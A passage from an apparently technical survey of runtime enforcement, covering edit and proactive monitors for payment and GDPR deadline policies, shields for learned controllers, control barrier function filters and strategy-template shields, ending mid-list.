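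| it cannot block a browse | no, the browse overtakes the pay | enforce the policy if the order of browse and pay does not matter |
| it cannot block a pay | no, the world may see a lone pay | add a confirm afterwards, if it has the authority |
| it cannot block or insert a confirm | yes, if it sees the confirm before it takes effect | release the pay just ahead of the confirm |

Giving a monitor more control over actions never reduces the set of policies it can enforce. A monitor that can only observe enforces just one policy, the one that accepts every run. Khoury and Hallé correct an earlier claim about programs that must release a resource after acquiring it. An edit automaton can enforce this rule for a single resource only if it controls every action that occurs between the acquisition and the release.

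### Adding actions after the fact

A monitor that cannot block or delay anything, but can add its own actions after each request, must change some valid runs. Khoury and Hallé therefore use a looser standard, under which the output must be valid and contain every requested action in the original order. They state that such a monitor can enforce a policy exactly when the policy contains another that is both a renewal and a liveness policy.

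The payment policy is both. The monitor passes each pay on and immediately adds a confirm, so it needs no buffer and never delays a pay. If the program later confirms the payment itself, the output has two confirms, which the looser standard permits. But the added confirm has real consequences, and the monitor issues it whether or not the program would have completed the purchase.

The theorem as stated is too strict, as Khoury and Hallé's own example shows. They enforce the rule that some action a must never occur twice in a row by inserting a different action after every a. This works even though no liveness policy can be contained in that rule, because no continuation repairs a run that already has two consecutive a's. The monitor only needs to be able to repair the runs that it allows to arise, so it is enough that after any valid output and any next request, some finite addition makes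 the run valid again. Under this weaker condition, the monitor that confirms each pay immediately also enforces the stricter payment policy, which forbids a second pay before a confirm.

### Requests that need an answer

Most programs call a function and wait for its result, rather than simply emitting actions. Ligatti and Reddy built this into a later model, the mandatory results automaton, which sits between the target and the system that carries out the target's actions. The monitor must return a result to the target before the target makes its next request. Khoury and Hallé note that the model also separates the target's actions from the system's, so that a theorem can refer to what passes on either side of the monitor.

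The rule about results shows exactly when the buffer works. Suppose a program requests a pay and expects a receipt number. The monitor cannot wait for the confirm, because the program will not request one until it has its receipt. The monitor has three choices:

- It can make the payment and return the real receipt. If the program then stops, the world has seen an unconfirmed pay.
- It can refuse and return an error. A program that was about to confirm then loses a valid purchase.
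- It can invent a receipt, let the program continue, and make the payment when the confirm arrives.

The third choice, the buffering monitor, is harmless if a pay action always returns just "accepted". If the action returns a receipt number, the monitor has to either predict the real number or invent one and replace it in everything the program does later. The payment must also be certain to succeed, because the monitor reports success before the bank responds. If the bank then declines the payment, the program may already have acted on the false report.

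An edit automaton can therefore enforce the payment policy if the monitor can predict or translate results. Otherwise, it cannot enforce the policy while letting valid purchases through unchanged. The same policy can thus be enforceable on one system and not on another, depending on how much information each action returns to the program.

### Actions that come from outside

The confirm from the bank is an input to the program. Inputs are harder to control than outputs because the environment determines when they arrive and what values they carry (Aceto, Cassar and colleagues, 2022, *Bidirectional Runtime Enforcement of First-Order Branching-Time Properties*). One remedy is to put a second monitor on the environment's side, where the program's inputs are still the environment's outputs. This requires access to the environment, which few operators have when the environment is their customers'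 bank.

With a monitor on the program's side only, the same effect takes different means for inputs and outputs.

| Effect | On an output of the program | On an input from the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent the action | drop it | close the port on which it would arrive |
| Make the action happen although the program would not perform or accept it | insert it | accept it from the environment and drop it |
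| Change its content | replace the value on its way out | replace the value on its way in |

Closing a port can leave the program waiting forever for an input unless the monitor supplies a default value. Aceto and colleagues return to the rule that a server must answer each request before it accepts another, now with a faulty server that needs one extra input at startup. Without a monitor, this server would accept two inputs in a row from the environment. A monitor can let the first input through, close the port and supply the second input itself. The environment then supplies one input and receives one answer, as the policy requires.

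Aceto and colleagues extended their result on suppression monitors to this setting. They showed that monitors that only prevent actions, apart from supplying default inputs where the program would otherwise be stuck, can enforce every policy in the safety part of their logic. Policies in this logic cannot restrict the value of an input, because the program does not control it.

For payments, the monitor can enforce "never pay twice before a confirm" by dropping the second pay. It cannot guarantee that a confirm eventually arrives, because the bank sends it. The monitor could send the program a default confirm, and the program would continue as if the bank had replied, but the bank would not have confirmed anything.

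### Delaying actions when time counts

Time-dependent actions need a separate theory because delaying an action changes the run, even if the monitor releases the action later. *Runtime Enforcement of Timed Properties Revisited* (Pinisetty, Falcone and colleagues, 2014) studies monitors that can only delay actions. It represents a run as a sequence of actions, each paired with the time since the previous action. The monitor keeps the actions and their order, and may lengthen the gaps between them but not shorten them.

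A firewall can use such a monitor to protect a server from overload by keeping requests at least five seconds apart. If requests arrive at seconds 4 and 5, the monitor forwards the first immediately and holds the other until second 9.

Pinisetty and colleagues proved that this works for every policy that a timed automaton can define, which is a finite automaton with clocks. Three guarantees hold:

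- The monitor releases an action only if its output will satisfy the policy at that moment or later.
- At every moment, the output is a beginning of the input with equal or longer gaps.
- The monitor releases each part of the run as early as the policy and the second guarantee allow.

None of these ensures that the monitor outputs a valid run in full. Suppose a confirm must follow each pay within ten minutes, and a program pays at minute 3 and confirms at minute 7. The monitor holds the pay until the confirm arrives, then outputs the pay at minute 7 and the confirm at minute 11, keeping the four-minute gap. Now suppose the policy also requires the pay to happen by minute 5, perhaps because an offer expires. The program's own run is still valid, but at minute 5 the monitor cannot yet determine whether a confirm will come. When the confirm arrives at minute 7, it is too late to output the pay,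 so the monitor never outputs anything.

Pinisetty and colleagues call such policies non-enforceable, and their example has the same form: a request must come within five time units and a grant within ten. Ligatti and colleagues warned about such time-dependent actions. A buffering monitor gains information by waiting, but here holding the request until the grant arrives can make the request miss its deadline.

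The method also assumes that the monitor computes instantly and that a delay does not influence what the program does next, which rules out the email. A monitor of this kind also cannot repair a late confirm. If the program waits twelve minutes before it confirms, the gap in the output will be at least twelve minutes.

### Acting before the deadline

All these monitors depend on the program to produce the good action eventually, except when they add one in response to a request. They cannot respond if the program does nothing. Bauer and colleagues worked around this for the ten-step rule with a timer whose signal counts as one of the program's actions. A proactive monitor doesn't need a timer because it can act at any time without a request.

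Hublet, Lima and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement*, built a monitor of this kind for rules with deadlines, such as those in the European data protection regulation, the GDPR. Some actions the monitor can cause, some it can suppress and others it can only observe. It interacts with the target in three ways:

1. Before the target performs actions that the monitor can suppress, it reports them. The monitor replies with the actions to drop and the actions to add.
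2. After the target performs actions that the monitor cannot suppress, it reports those too. The monitor can only reply with actions to add.
3. Just before each tick of the clock, the monitor can order actions of its own, even if the target has reported nothing.

The third way makes deadlines enforceable. One such deadline requires a company to delete a user's data within 30 days of a request, and the monitor can order deletions. In the paper's example, a user requests deletion on day 10, and the company's system does nothing more until day 50.

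| Day | Report from the system | Days left | Order from the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | deletion request | 30 | none |
| 11 to 39 | nothing | 29 down to 1 | none |
| 40 | nothing | 0 | delete the data |
| 50 | use of other data | no open request | none |

The monitor waits until the last moment, so if the system had deleted the data itself on any day up to the fortieth, the monitor would have changed nothing.

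### Why a deadline calls for a monitor that can act

The ten-step rule for releasing a resource was not a safety policy, because a program that stopped early left a run that could still be repaired. That case does not arise for Hublet and colleagues, who judge only infinite runs, in which time continues after the program has stopped. If a pay at time t has no confirm by t + 30, the run cannot be repaired once the clock passes t + 30. Every violation of the confirmation rule therefore becomes definite at some finite point, so the rule is a safety policy.

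A halting monitor still cannot enforce the policy, for the same reason as the ten-minute rule. Delaying the pay action does not help, because that changes the timing of a valid run. Only a monitor that can perform the confirm action itself can enforce the policy. It lets the pay action through, waits, and confirms at the last moment if the program has not.

A monitor could be sound by blocking every pay action, even those the policy allows. Hublet and colleagues call a policy enforceable when a sound monitor exists for it, and treat transparency as a separate question. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024) uses the stricter term "transparently enforceable" for policies that a monitor can enforce while causing or suppressing actions only when the policy would otherwise be violated.

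Hublet and colleagues proved that, in this model, every policy with a sound and transparent monitor is a safety policy. Schneider's limit applies again because the monitor can no longer hold actions in a buffer until the execution satisfies the policy. But with a clock in the model, safety includes obligations with deadlines, which are often what operators want when they ask for something good to happen "eventually".

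If a policy sets no deadline, the monitor has no last moment at which it must act. One procedure for recognising enforceable policies therefore rejects "whoever collects data must eventually delete it" if the monitor can cause only the deletion, because it could postpone the deletion forever. Some policies without a deadline can be enforced, but only with unnecessary interventions. Suppose every `pay` event must either raise an alert at once or eventually receive a `confirm`, and the monitor can raise alerts. The monitor cannot predict whether a `confirm` will come, so it raises an alert at every `pay` that has no `confirm` yet. This satisfies the policy, but it also raises alerts for programs that were going to confirm.

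### Numbered payments with a deadline

The policies in this work are first-order, meaning that actions carry data and a rule can apply to each value separately. One example is the numbered payment policy, which the edit automaton could not enforce because the busy program always had a payment open.

With a 30-day deadline for each confirm, a proactive monitor can handle the busy program. It passes every action on immediately and keeps a list of open payments with their deadlines. It removes a payment from the list when its confirm arrives, and issues the confirm itself if the deadline is about to expire. Its memory use depends on the number of open payments, and it doesn't need to store any browsing in between.

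In exchange, an unconfirmed pay action may be visible to the outside world for up to 30 days. The edit automaton exposed one only briefly, while it emptied its buffer. A monitor that only guarantees to close an open payment later does not help an operator who cannot tolerate one.

A monitor that performs actions can also trigger its own rules. Suppose a rule requires a payment n + 1 for every payment n, and the monitor can make payments. One payment by the program would then commit the monitor to an endless series of payments, all due at the same moment. Hublet, Lima and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement*, exclude such policies by checking the functions that a rule uses to compute new values. If the monitor's actions can lead to further actions, those functions may produce only values from a finite set.

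### Speed and correct reports

A monitor that promises to act before a deadline has to be fast enough to do so. Hublet and colleagues state the requirement for the interval t between two clock ticks:

t > δ_S + 2δ_C + δ_E

Here δ_S is the longest time the target needs to report its actions and carry out the monitor's orders, δ_C is the longest time a message takes in one direction, and δ_E is the monitor's longest computing time. The monitor must also receive reports in the order the actions happened. These conditions are easy to meet when the clock ticks once a day, but when it ticks every millisecond, a single slow message can void the guarantee.

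Hublet and colleagues tested their first tool, WhyEnf, on GDPR rules and a log from a real system. They report that it enforced all the rules that an existing monitoring tool could check, in real time and with modest overhead. The prepared log contained 5,630 events over 515 days, or about eleven a day, so the monitor had few events to process at the original system's pace. But a proactive monitor may have to perform many of the required actions itself. One rule requires the company, within 30 days of a deletion request, to notify every third party that has received the user's data. The log contains 982 cases of sharing and 8 deletion requests but no notifications, so the monitor had to send every notification required when a request concerned shared data.

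Their 2025 tool, EnfGuard, runs up to 30 times faster than earlier work. On six benchmarks with real and synthetic policies and logs, it kept up with rates of up to 1,000 to 10,000 events per second. The developers made these measurements themselves, and a high event rate does not show that the tool meets the timing condition, which depends on its slowest response. EnfGuard also accepts rules that count and compare, such as raising an alert when a data centre's servers have restarted unusually often within half an hour.

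The older, simpler monitors in this group act only in response to the target. For these monitors, *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (2022) showed that a policy from a large class of safety policies is enforceable if and only if it is equivalent to one written in a restricted form. A program can check whether a policy has that form, but no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary policy in the full logic is enforceable.

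All these guarantees cover only the actions that the target reports. A policy usually refers to abstract events such as "pay", while the program calls particular functions with particular arguments. Hublet, Basin and colleagues note in *Instrumenting Runtime Enforcement* that developers have to make sure each action reports the right event. If a program can reach the bank through a function that does not report a "pay" event, the monitor cannot detect that a "confirm" is due.

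## What can a shield around a learned controller guarantee?

A robot needs a motor command at every step, and its surroundings keep changing while a monitor waits. The monitor therefore cannot hold back a doubtful command until later ones make the run valid. Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) faced the same problem in *Shield Synthesis*, with hardware that must produce an output at every clock tick. Their monitor, which they named a shield, can only replace an output with a different one in the same step. It cannot halt the system or add or remove time steps.

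Even halting, which is enough to enforce safety policies in Schneider's setting, can fail here. Suppose a robot moves along a corridor with cells 0 to 4, where cell 4 is a stairwell. At each step the robot moves left, stays or moves right, and a gust may then push it one cell to the right. If the shield stops the robot in cell 3, the next gust pushes it down the stairs. The shield cannot block the gust, so it has to choose actions that are safe whether or not a gust follows. Enforcement becomes a game in which the shield picks the actions, the environment picks the gusts, and the shield wins if the robot never reaches the stairwell.

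### Computing the winning region

Let G be the set of safe states, which here are cells 0 to 3. Let f(x, u) be the set of states that may follow when the system takes action u in state x. In the corridor, f(3, left) = {2, 3}, because the robot moves to cell 2 and a gust may push it back to cell 3. In cell 0, "left" has the same effect as "stay".

The winning region W contains the states from which some strategy keeps the system in G forever, whatever the environment does. The standard algorithm, which Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, also use, starts with all safe states and removes those that cannot be defended:

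1. Set S₀ = G.
2. Compute Sᵢ₊₁ = {x ∈ Sᵢ | ∃u: f(x, u) ⊆ Sᵢ}.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes. The remaining set is W.

In each state x of W, the shield permits the actions that cannot lead out of W:

permitted(x) = {u | f(x, u) ⊆ W}

In the corridor, every cell from 0 to 3 has at least one action that keeps the robot in those cells, so the algorithm removes nothing and W = {0, 1, 2, 3}.

| Cell | After "left" | After "stay" | After "right" | Permitted |
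|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 or 2 | all three |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 | all three |
| 2 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 | 3 or 4 | left, stay |
| 3 | 2 or 3 | 3 or 4 | 4 | left |

A system that starts in W always has a permitted action, and every permitted action keeps it in W. The environment can eventually force a violation from any state the algorithm has removed, because it can respond to every action by moving the system to an unsafe state or to one removed in an earlier round. If there are finitely many states, the algorithm finishes in time proportional to the number of states and transitions.

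The result can change sharply with the model. If a gust may push the robot up to two cells, "left" no longer protects it in cell 3, so the algorithm removes that cell. It then removes cell 2, because a gust can push the robot from there into cell 3. The set shrinks from {0, 1, 2, 3} to {0, 1, 2}, then to {0, 1}, and then to nothing. No shield exists, even for a robot that starts in cell 0, because repeated gusts push it right faster than it can move left.

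A shield built this way is sound, but it is not transparent in the earlier sense. Suppose the controller chooses "stay" in cell 3 and no gust comes. The run would have been valid, but the shield has already changed the action to "left" because it has to act before any gust. Shields are instead designed for minimal interference, overriding an action only if the environment could then make a violation unavoidable.

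If several safe replacements exist, minimal interference doesn't determine which one the shield should use. Corsi and colleagues use the one closest to the controller's own command, and note that choosing the best replacement for the long run is an open problem.

### Correcting a system that does not know about the correction

Bloem and colleagues designed their shields for circuits too complex to verify in full. The shield enforces a few critical rules, and its construction does not depend on how the circuit works inside. One example is a controller for the traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road. The rules are:

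- The two roads never have green at the same time.
- Both roads have red when an emergency vehicle approaches.
- Green never passes from one road to the other without a step in which both have red.

Suppose the farm road's light is green and the controller wrongly turns both lights green. The shield can keep only the farm road's light green, or turn both lights red. It can't determine which of these the controller should have produced, but that affects whether the controller's next output counts as another error. The shield therefore tracks both possibilities. If the controller next gives green to the highway alone, only the both-red possibility fits the rules, and the shield continues from there.

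The shield should also return control quickly. A *k-stabilising* shield may deviate from the controller's output for at most k consecutive steps, starting when a violation would otherwise become unavoidable. If the controller makes another error during these steps, the shield enters a fail-safe mode where it still enforces the rules but no longer limits its deviations. The synthesis tool tries k = 1 first and increases k until it finds a shield. For the traffic lights, it found one with k = 1 in a fraction of a second.

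The time for synthesis is at most of the order of

k² · 2^(2|R|) · |V|⁴ · |R|²

where |R| is the number of states in the automaton for the rules to be enforced, and |V| is the number for rules that the circuit is already known to obey. The size of the circuit does not appear, but the cost can grow exponentially with the rules, so the method suits short lists of critical requirements.

For some systems, no k is large enough. *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues, 2016) describes a surveillance drone that must leave a restricted zone within two steps. When the planner commands the drone to stay in the zone, the shield sends it to a waypoint outside. The planner keeps issuing commands as if the drone were still in the zone, and the drone may be unable to reach the next waypoint directly. Under some sequences of commands, the drone never gets back to the planned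 route.

Humphrey and colleagues' alternative, an *admissible* shield, guarantees recovery within a fixed number of steps where that is possible. Elsewhere it chooses corrections, such as telling the drone to wait, that allow the earliest recovery if the planner's later commands help. It also tolerates further errors during recovery. The shield still enforces the safety rules throughout, and only its guarantee about returning control is weaker.

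### Shielding during training and at deployment

In reinforcement learning, a controller learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) placed a shield in the learning loop. The shield handles safety while the controller learns to perform well, so the designer needs only a coarse model of the environment that covers everything relevant to safety.

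Their example is a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. The controller has to learn how the heater's energy use depends on the water level. The designer does know that up to one litre flows out per second, and that between one and two litres flow in per second while the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

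The shield has to track both the water level and how recently the valve switched, so the game combines the automaton for the rules with the model of the tank, giving 602 states. The resulting shield prevents the controller from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because up to six litres could flow in before the controller may close the valve again. When the level runs low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least four litres, since three could drain after the valve closes.

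Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places for the shield. A *preemptive* shield gives the controller a list of safe actions to choose from. A *post-posed* shield checks the chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe. The post-posed version also works with a finished controller that was not designed to have a shield.

During training, the shield prevents accidents while the controller is still trying out actions, but it also changes what the controller learns. With a preemptive shield, the controller learns to solve the original problem with the unsafe actions removed. With a post-posed shield, the designer has to decide how to reward an action that never happened. Suppose the corridor robot chooses "stay" in cell 3 and the shield moves it left:

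- The designer can penalise "stay". The controller then learns to avoid it, without ever falling down the stairs, but nothing guarantees that it will always do so.
- The designer can credit "stay" with the reward that the move left earned. The controller then has no reason to stop choosing "stay", since the shield always corrects it.

In both cases, the shield has to stay in place after training. A controller trained behind a shield may be less safe without it than we would expect from its record, because the record contains none of the accidents the shield prevented.

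At deployment, the controller may no longer be learning, in which case the shield only has to correct its actions. Corsi and colleagues call shielding during training "pre-shielding" and shielding at deployment "post-shielding". These terms describe when the shield operates, while "preemptive" and "post-posed" describe where it sits relative to the controller.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee does not depend on how the controller works or how well it has learned. Even a controller that picks actions at random stays safe if the system starts in the winning region, the model includes everything the environment can do, the shield's commands take effect on time, and the shield receives the correct state. Errors in perception can therefore undermine the guarantee.

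If the model is wrong, the shield may permit a fatal action. Suppose the designer computed the corridor shield for gusts of one cell, and a gust of two cells arrives just after the robot moves left from cell 3. The robot lands in the stairwell even though the shield followed its table exactly.

In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, the game counts as won once the environment does something the model excludes. From then on the shield may permit every action, because it only has to work in environments that fit the model. An operator could use such an event as an alarm, since it proves the model wrong.

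The shield also does not guarantee that the controller completes its task. If the corridor robot has to collect a parcel from cell 3, it can get there only if a gust pushes it, because the shield never lets it move right from cell 2. A robot that stays in cells 0 and 1 forever satisfies the safety policy, so guaranteeing progress takes a separate requirement.

### When the safety rules change

A robot in unfamiliar territory discovers obstacles as it moves, and each new obstacle changes the safety policy. Corsi and colleagues studied a robot that sees only a small square around itself. They divided the square into at least 400 cells, any of which may contain an obstacle. Preparing a shield for every arrangement of obstacles would mean solving at least 2⁴⁰⁰ games, and computing a new shield from scratch at every step is slow.

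The method prepares one shield per cell in advance, and each shield enforces the rule "avoid this cell". At run time, it combines the shields for the cells that contain obstacles and permits only the actions that all of them permit.

This intersection may leave no action. Suppose the robot is in cell 3 of the corridor when its sensors detect a box in cell 2. The shield for the stairwell permits only "left", and the shield for the box forbids "left". So the method runs the winning-region algorithm again on the remaining actions to remove such dead ends and the actions that could lead to them. This is faster than starting from scratch because the individual shields have already ruled out many actions.

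The robot also has to avoid driving into a dead end that it cannot yet see. The shield treats everything outside the visible square as an obstacle, so its plan never depends on unseen ground. If no shield computed from a new view covers the robot's current position, the robot keeps using the previous shield. Corsi and colleagues proved that the robot then remains safe and always has a permitted action, as long as the obstacles do not move.

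On a personal computer, the preparation took about 3 minutes with the coarsest grid and 19 with the finest. In 70 randomly generated navigation tasks, adapting the shield took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per step on average, up to five times faster than recomputing it. But the robot's model advances in steps of 0.1 seconds, so a shield that needs a second or more would not finish in time. The proof of safety therefore does not apply to a real robot without faster computation or longer steps.

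Corsi and colleagues report a 100% safety rate, which they call unsurprising because the shields are correct by construction. Some of the simulated robots got stuck and made no further progress.

### Limits on speed and acceleration

A position can be safe for a parked car and hopeless for a fast one. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, built shields for limits on speed, acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. They compute these quantities from successive positions. If sₜ is the position at step t and each step lasts one unit of time, the acceleration is

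sₜ − 2sₜ₋₁ + sₜ₋₂

Suppose a car was at position 14 and is now at 18. If it moves to 20 next, its acceleration is 20 − 2 × 18 + 14 = −2, so its speed falls by two. The shield needs the car's current and previous positions to check this move.

More generally, a rule of order k concerns k + 1 consecutive positions. Speed has order 1, acceleration order 2 and jerk order 3. Cano and colleagues proved that a shield for such a rule never needs more than the last k positions, counting the current one, because the candidate move supplies the remaining one. They also proved that, from order 2 upwards, some rules need all k. In their proof, the environment reveals one of two signals, the system passes through k − 1 identical-looking cells, and the controller then has to reproduce the signal. A shield that remembers fewer than k positions has lost the signal by then.

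The number of possible histories grows quickly with k. Cano and colleagues therefore compared three ways to compute the same shield: a baseline that stores k + 1 positions, a direct method that stores k, and an iterative method that handles position first, then speed, then acceleration. The iterative method discards histories that break a simpler rule before it checks the more complex rules. The table shows four of their tests, which simulate a car on a grid and stop after 60 seconds. The two tests on the 20 × 20 grid differ only in their limits on the first five derivatives of position, which the table lists in order, starting with speed.

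| Grid | Baseline | Direct method | Iterative method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 × 40 | 39.7 s | 1.92 s | 1.37 s |
| 20 × 20, limits 4, 4, 6, 6, 20 | 52.8 s | 8.1 s | 2.54 s |
| 20 × 20, limits 3, 3, 6, 10, 20 | 46.5 s | 5.44 s | 6.52 s |
| 470 × 120 | over 60 s | 48.1 s | 19.1 s |

The iterative method is faster than the direct method when the simpler rules eliminate many histories, and slightly slower when they eliminate few. On one larger problem, all three ran out of time. In simulated drives, the shields that also limited the higher derivatives kept the car away from high speeds and sharp turns, so its journeys tended to take longer.

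### Repairing the controller itself

A shield has to run for as long as the controller does. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) instead presents ReachECO, a method that changes the controller so that it passes a safety check without a shield. ReachECO applies to controllers that divide the state space into finitely many cells and assign one fixed action to each. It uses a model that includes every behaviour the system can produce and possibly some that it cannot.

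The repair has to reach back in time, because the action just before a crash is often not the one that caused it. A car may already be too fast to brake. ReachECO proceeds as follows:

1. It computes all the states that the system might reach from the starting states, step by step, until a violation appears possible.
2. It searches for other actions at that point that would keep the system safe.
3. If it finds none, it goes back one step and searches for a safe continuation that is one step longer.
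4. It combines the changes so that each cell still has a single action, and then checks the repaired controller from the earliest step affected.

ReachECO returns either a certified controller or "unknown". The certificate covers every run from the starting states. It holds for a fixed number of steps, or forever if the set of reachable states stops growing. The method finds a repair if the search tries every available action and some assignment of actions to cells is safe under the model.

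Kresse and colleagues tested it on an adaptive cruise control that must not hit the car in front. It repaired all five trained controllers, with certificates that hold for unlimited time, and raised their average reward from 2,434 to 3,861. It took about 19 seconds per controller when given only the definition of a collision and full braking as the corrective action, and about 2 seconds when also given the exact set of states from which a collision is unavoidable. For comparison, they retrained controllers for another 200,000 steps with an existing method, and none became safe in every test.

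The changes can be small. In a docking task, ReachECO changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total, in the controller with the most unsafe behaviour. However, all three test problems have few dimensions, and the search takes a lot of computation when a mistake leads to a violation only many steps later.

The third test involved a car that had behaved safely in 1,000 simulated runs. The check still found a possible violation after three steps, and ReachECO removed it in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells, some of which the simulated runs almost never visited. Either the simulations had missed a rare but real fault, or the model was coarse enough to include a crash that could not happen. Kresse and colleagues could not determine which, but either way the controller could not be certified without the changes.

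## Can a shield make a learned controller achieve something?

A safety shield does not make the corridor robot complete its task. The shield permits both "left" and "stay" in cell 2, so a learned controller that always chooses "stay" there can keep the robot waiting forever. If a gust pushes the robot into cell 3, the shield only moves it back to cell 2, where it continues to wait.

### Safe but stuck

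The corridor robot waits because its controller chooses to. In continuous control, the safety mechanism itself can bring a robot to a standstill on its way to a goal. Engineers there often use a control barrier function, a function h of the system's state that is zero or positive exactly when the state is safe. At every moment, a filter allows only commands that satisfy

ḣ + α(h) ≥ 0

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Well inside the safe set, h may fall quickly, but on the boundary, where h is 0, it may not fall at all, so the system cannot leave. The filter chooses among the remaining commands by solving a small optimisation problem, a quadratic program.

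Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, studied a version in which the same program also steers the system towards its goal. A function V measures how far away the goal is. The program requires V to fall, but relaxes this requirement where it conflicts with safety. In their example, a robot moves across a plane towards the origin, past a round obstacle with radius 1.5 and centre (0, 3). The distance function is

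V(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁² + ½x₂²

The robot can get stuck at (0, 4.5), on the far side of the obstacle from the goal. To get around the obstacle, it would have to move sideways, and V weights sideways distance six times as heavily as distance straight ahead. V therefore rises along the obstacle's edge in both directions, and the robot stops. If pushed slightly, it returns to the same point. Reis and colleagues explain that the robot gets stuck because the curve of constant V through that point bends more sharply than the obstacle's edge. In their simulation, even a robot that started at (4, 4), well away from the obstacle, failed to reach the goal.

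Their remedy rotates V as the robot approaches the obstacle, so the robot can slide past it. They proved that this leaves no resting point on the boundary and keeps the system safe. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) located all possible resting points for a broad class of systems and proposed another modified program.

According to *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026), a filter around a linear controller always creates at least one unwanted resting point when there is a single round obstacle. At best, there is only one and it is unstable, so the slightest disturbance moves the system away from it. In the paper's example, the point was stable before training and trapped robots that started in a certain region. After training, every trajectory shown reached the goal.

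A filtered system can also drift away without limit instead of getting stuck at an unwanted resting point. *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026) gives conditions under which each of these happens, and conditions under which the system always reaches its goal. *Regions of Attraction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Stable Planar Linear Systems* (Kiss, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) works out the two-dimensional case with one straight boundary and a controller that is stable without the filter. The outcome depends on the sign of one parameter, determined by the system and the boundary. For one sign, the filtered system reaches the goal from every starting point. For the other, the filter adds a resting point on the boundary, and from some starting points the system stays safe but never reaches the goal. Adjusting how strongly the filter reacts changes which starting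 points lead to the goal but cannot remove the extra resting point.

### Sure and almost-sure enforcement

Suppose the corridor robot has a charger in cell 0. The robot must end a step there infinitely often and must never reach the stairwell. The charging requirement is a liveness policy, so together the two requirements mix safety and liveness. Whether a shield can enforce both depends on the kind of gusts the robot faces.

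An adversary who controls the gusts can keep the robot from ever charging. When the robot moves left from cell 1 into cell 0, a gust pushes it back before the step ends. A gust at every step cancels every move to the left, whatever the shield does.

Now suppose a gust comes at each step with probability ½, whatever the robot does. From cell 3, a robot that always moves left needs three steps without a gust to reach the charger, so it arrives after six steps on average. An endless series of gusts is still possible, but its probability is 0.

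This is the difference between two standards of enforcement:

- *Sure enforcement* requires every possible run to satisfy the policy, so it treats chance as an opponent.
- *Almost-sure enforcement* requires the policy to hold with probability 1. Runs that violate it may exist, but together they have probability 0.

In a model with finitely many states and fixed probabilities, almost-sure enforcement depends only on which outcomes are possible, not on how likely they are. If gusts came 99% of the time, the same robot would still reach its charger with probability 1, but it would need 300 steps on average instead of six. The gusts have to be random, because a gust that came every time the robot headed for the charger would keep it from ever getting there.

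For safety policies in such a model, the two standards are equivalent, because any possible violation occurs within finitely many steps and so has positive probability.

### Why liveness has no most permissive shield

Corsi and colleagues point out that a safety policy that a controller can enforce has a unique most permissive controller, which allows everything that any other safe controller allows. This lets a shield interfere as little as possible. They note that liveness policies have no such controller.

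The corridor example shows why. One possible shield allows at most ten actions other than "left" between two visits to the charger, then requires "left" until the robot arrives. With random gusts, this shield enforces charging almost surely. Any higher limit also works and makes the shield more permissive. But a shield that allowed everything any of these shields allows would never forbid "stay" in cell 2, so the robot could wait there forever. A timeout on unconfirmed payments had the same problem, because any fixed limit is stricter than the policy.

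### Strategy templates

Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, avoid choosing a fixed limit. Their shields, called STARs (strategy-template-based adaptive runtime shields), work from a *strategy template*. A template places three kinds of conditions on pairs of a state and an action:

| Kind | Condition on the run |
|---|---|
| unsafe pair | the system never takes this action in this state |
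| co-live pair | the system takes this action in this state only finitely often |
| live group, a set of pairs | if the run visits the group's states infinitely often, the system takes actions from the group infinitely often |

Algorithms from earlier work compute a template for any ω-regular policy (one that a finite automaton reading infinite runs can recognise). In the worst case, this takes no longer than computing a single strategy. Every controller that meets the template's conditions enforces the policy from any state in the winning region. One template covers infinitely many strategies because it does not fix when the system must take a live action. The algorithm treats random outcomes as an opponent's moves for sure enforcement, but keeps them random for almost-sure enforcement.

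With random gusts, a template for the corridor has these conditions:

- The unsafe pairs are "right" in cell 2, and "stay" and "right" in cell 3.
- There are three live groups, each with one pair: "left" in cell 3, "left" in cell 2 and "left" in cell 1.

If the robot keeps visiting cell 3, it keeps moving left from there, so with probability 1 it keeps reaching cell 2, then cell 1 and finally the charger. Merging the three groups into one would not work, because the robot could then satisfy the condition by moving left from cell 3 infinitely often while choosing "stay" every time it was in cell 2.

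The charging policy needs no co-live pairs, but the policy "from some point on, never be in cell 3" needs two, "right" in cell 1 and "stay" in cell 2. This second policy is a persistence policy, like "the program eventually stops writing to the log", which no edit automaton can enforce because edit automata must leave valid runs unchanged. A shield may change valid runs, so it can stop the robot from entering cell 3 after a number of visits, even if the robot was about to stop going there anyway.

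### How a STAR changes the controller's choice

Many learned controllers choose their actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the state. Let μ(u) be the probability that the controller gives to action u in the current state x. The operator sets an enforcement parameter γ > 0 and a threshold θ > 0. The STAR first gives each action a weight:

- w(u) = 0 if (x, u) is an unsafe pair
- w(u) = μ(u) − γ·n if (x, u) is a co-live pair, where n is the number of times the system has already taken it
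- w(u) = μ(u) + γ·m if (x, u) belongs to a live group, where m is the number of visits to the group's states since the system last took an action from the group
- w(u) = μ(u) otherwise

It then turns the weights into probabilities:

1. It replaces negative weights with 0 and divides each weight by their total.
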